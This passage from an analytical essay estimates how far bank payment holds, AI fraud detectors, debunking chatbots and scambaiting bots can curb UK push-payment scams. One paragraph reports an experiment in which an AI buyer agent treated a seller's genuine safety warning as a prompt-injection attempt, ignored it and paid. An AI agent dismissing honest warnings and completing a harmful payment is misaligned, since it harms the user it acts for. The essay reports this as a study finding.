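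The three tries are unlikely to be independent. If the bank stops a payment because other victims have reported the account, it will stop a second payment to that account too. If it misses one because the payee and amount look ordinary, it will probably miss the next. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore probably between 30% and 66%, and scammers can push it towards 66% by changing the account, the amount or the payment route after each failure.

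The 70% is also a guess. UK Finance says banks stopped 70p in every £1 of attempted fraud in 2025, but that figure covers unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen cards. In a paper on delaying payments, UK Finance says it does not collect data on the authorised payments that banks prevent. Without that data, nobody outside the banks can work out what share of APP fraud their gates stop.

### Honest payments held by mistake

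The earlier example, in which 100 of a million payments are fraudulent, used an invented but realistic rate. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts fraud of all kinds at about 1 in 10,000 payments.

If a detector catches 70% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments, then in a million payments that include 100 frauds, it stops 70 frauds and holds about 5,000 honest payments. That is about 71 honest payments held for each fraud stopped, so nearly 99% of the payments it holds are honest.

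Banks probably flag fewer payments than that. The Treasury's impact assessment for *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, the law that allowed longer holds, estimated that between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments trigger a fraud alert, with a best estimate of 0.12%. Those figures include real frauds, and a bank need not hold every payment that triggers an alert. They are also uncertain. The Treasury first estimated 16 million to 27 million alerts, then found a spreadsheet error and revised this to 2.7 million to 16.4 million.

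Whether the gate is worth having depends on the cost of each delay. Stopping 70 payments of £1,110 saves about £78,000. Dividing that by the number of honest payments held gives the most that an average delay can cost before the gate does more harm than good:

| Honest payments wrongly held (assumed) | Number per million | For each fraud stopped | Break-even cost of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 71 | £16 |
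| 0.12% | 1,200 | 17 | £65 |
| 0.04% | 400 | 6 | £194 |

Suppose staff spend 20 minutes on each held payment at £30 an hour, which costs £10. Suppose also that one in 500 delays costs a customer £5,000, perhaps because a house purchase falls through, which adds an average of £10 per delay. At this assumed total of £20 per delay, holding 0.12% of honest payments would be worthwhile, but holding 0.5% would not. The Treasury estimated that the law would bring a net benefit of £87.7 million, but it did not put a price on delays to honest customers.

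The table keeps detection at 70% throughout, which is optimistic because a bank that flags fewer payments will usually miss more fraud. If cutting wrongful holds to 0.04% also cut detection to 40%, the bank would hold ten honest payments for each fraud it stopped, and 60 frauds would get through instead of 30.

Freezing accounts would make false alarms more harmful, because customers flagged for legitimate payments would also lose access to the rest of their money. A bank could reduce that harm by blocking only transfers to new payees, so that wages, rent and card payments would still go through.

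More fraud would make each hold easier to justify. If AI raised the number of fraudulent payments from 100 to 1,000 per million and the detector worked equally well, it would stop 700 frauds while holding the same 5,000 honest payments, or about seven for each fraud stopped. The break-even cost of a delay would rise from £16 to about £156. Total losses would still be ten times higher, because 300 frauds would get through instead of 30.

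### Whether gates can keep up

Gates have an advantage because money moves through few places. Scammers can tell millions of different stories, but 23 firms handle about 95% of Faster Payments transfers, and those firms can detect a suspicious payment without refuting the story behind it.

AI can also improve the detectors. In a pilot organised by Pay.UK, which runs the UK's national payment systems, several companies used their models to search past payments for frauds that the banks' systems had missed. According to Visa, its model found 54% of them, against a pilot average of 40%. Business Weekly's *Featurespace and Pay.UK pilot takes scam-busting tech to new heights* reports that the fraud-detection company Featurespace found 56% using generative AI, while flagging five honest payments for every fraud.

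Assuming a bank already catches 70 frauds out of 100, a model that finds 40% of the rest would catch another 12. The share missed would fall from 30% to 18%, but the bank would also flag 60 more honest payments. Live results would probably be worse, because these results come from companies selling the models and are based on past payments, where scammers cannot change their tactics.

UK gates seem to have coped with some growth in attacks. BioCatch, in a foreword to UK Finance's annual report, says scam attempts at nine UK institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Confirmed APP cases rose by only 7%. If both figures described the same scams, the share succeeding would have fallen by about a third. But BioCatch's count can also rise when its software gets better at recognising scams.

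Card fraud shows how criminals adapt when a gate works. Banks began sending one-time passcodes to confirm online purchases, and criminals now often talk customers into giving them the passcode. UK Finance credits such checks with reducing the average loss per case. Between 2016 and 2025, the average loss from stolen card details used remotely fell from £300 to £132, but the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses barely changed, from £432 million to £424 million. The gate still helped, because losses on all types of card fraud fell by about a third relative to card turnover.

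AI would make it easier for scammers to target more people by lowering the cost of each additional victim. Scammers can also split payments or switch to foreign transfers and cryptocurrency.

Banks will also struggle to find enough staff. If every alert in the Treasury's range led to a 20-minute call, and each employee spent 1,500 hours a year on calls (both assumed), UK banks would need between 600 and 3,600 full-time callers. A national banking system could afford that, but some victims need several long conversations, and a bank that hurries them will release payments it should have stopped.

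The Philadelphia Fed's *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (2026) summarises an argument that AI helps banks most by spotting uncertainty early and slowing risky payments, which gives people more time to judge them. On this view, a detector does not have to identify fraud with certainty. But the extra time helps only if someone is free to investigate, so a bank that adds detectors without adding investigators will mostly lengthen the queue of payments awaiting review.

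More persuasive lies can still weaken a payment hold, because the bank may have to convince the victim that the payment is a scam before the hold ends. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a bank detects and holds 70% of fraudulent payments and convinces 80% of the victims involved, while the rest go on to pay. It stops 56% of the payments. If more persuasive AI and better coaching of victims cut the share convinced to 40%, the bank stops only 28%, even though it detects as many as before. The share that gets through rises from 44% to 72%, which increases losses by 64%.

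### Whether corrections can keep up

A chatbot that spends ten minutes rebutting one person's false belief costs about as much to run as one that deceives her, so a defender no longer needs a human fact-checker for every conversation. Correcting beliefs also addresses harms that gating actions cannot stop, such as a patient giving up her medicine or a voter acting on a false story.

According to *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), scammers reuse a successful story across victims and regions with small changes. This reuse also helps the defence, because a defender who spots the story early could warn many people before it reaches them. Training did not help the employees studied by Lain and colleagues, but their reports of suspicious emails quickly revealed new campaigns. A bank or phone company could collect customers' reports in the same way and use AI to group messages that use the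 same story in different words.

The scammer usually has the advantage in timing because he chooses when to start the conversation. Suppose an AI debunker would change the minds of half the victims who talked to it, but only one in ten opened it before paying. It would prevent 5% of the payments. Doubling its persuasiveness would raise that to 10%, and so would getting one more victim in ten to use it before paying. Better arguments alone could not prevent more than 10%, because the other 90% of victims would pay before opening the debunker.

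Correcting false beliefs also requires trust. A victim coached by a scammer may dismiss the debunker, and an AI that phones people about suspicious payments sounds a lot like the scams it warns them about. A bank could avoid the second problem by putting the warning in its own app, where the customer knows who sent it.

AI agents that act for people may have a similar problem. In Squire's experiment, a seller played by Meta's Muse stopped to give a genuine safety warning, but the AI buyer treated it as an attempt to hijack its instructions, ignored it and paid. Buyers played by Muse reasoned this way in 35 conversations. Developers train agents to distrust planted commands, and an honest warning can look like one. The warning therefore needs to come through a channel the agent has reason to trust, such as its user's bank.

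A payment hold can solve the timing problem by letting the bank correct the victim's false belief before the money is sent. A debunker that convinces half the victims it reaches would prevent 5% of fraudulent payments if it reached 10% of victims in time. It would prevent 35% if the bank detected and held 70% of fraudulent payments and opened a conversation with each affected customer. These numbers are also assumed, but the sevenfold gain comes entirely from reaching more victims in time.

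### Chatbots that bait scammers

Defenders can also use scambaiting chatbots, which pose as victims to get account details from scammers. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system that exchanged 18,797 messages with real scammers in 2,638 conversations over five months.

Baiting could lower two terms in the loss model. A human scammer who spends an hour on a chatbot has less time to reach real people. If he reveals a mule account, the bank that holds it can block payments from every victim he sends there, whatever story he told them. Wasting scammers' time will matter less as they automate, since an AI's conversation with a fake victim costs only a fraction of a cent, but the account details will still be valuable.

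Scammers will try to tell real victims from fake ones. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models this as a game in which the scammer keeps revising his estimate of whether he is talking to a bot. Screening for bots protects his accounts but takes effort and may drive away real victims. Over time, the scammer also loses mule accounts, and the defender loses email identities that scammers have learned to recognise.

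Whether baiting reduces losses therefore depends on how quickly gangs can replace the accounts they lose. UK Finance counted 12,438 mules disrupted in 2025, or about one for every 42 fraudulent APP payments. Exposing an account may save only the few victims who were about to pay into it if the gang can recruit another mule the same afternoon, but it could stop hundreds of payments if recruitment takes weeks.
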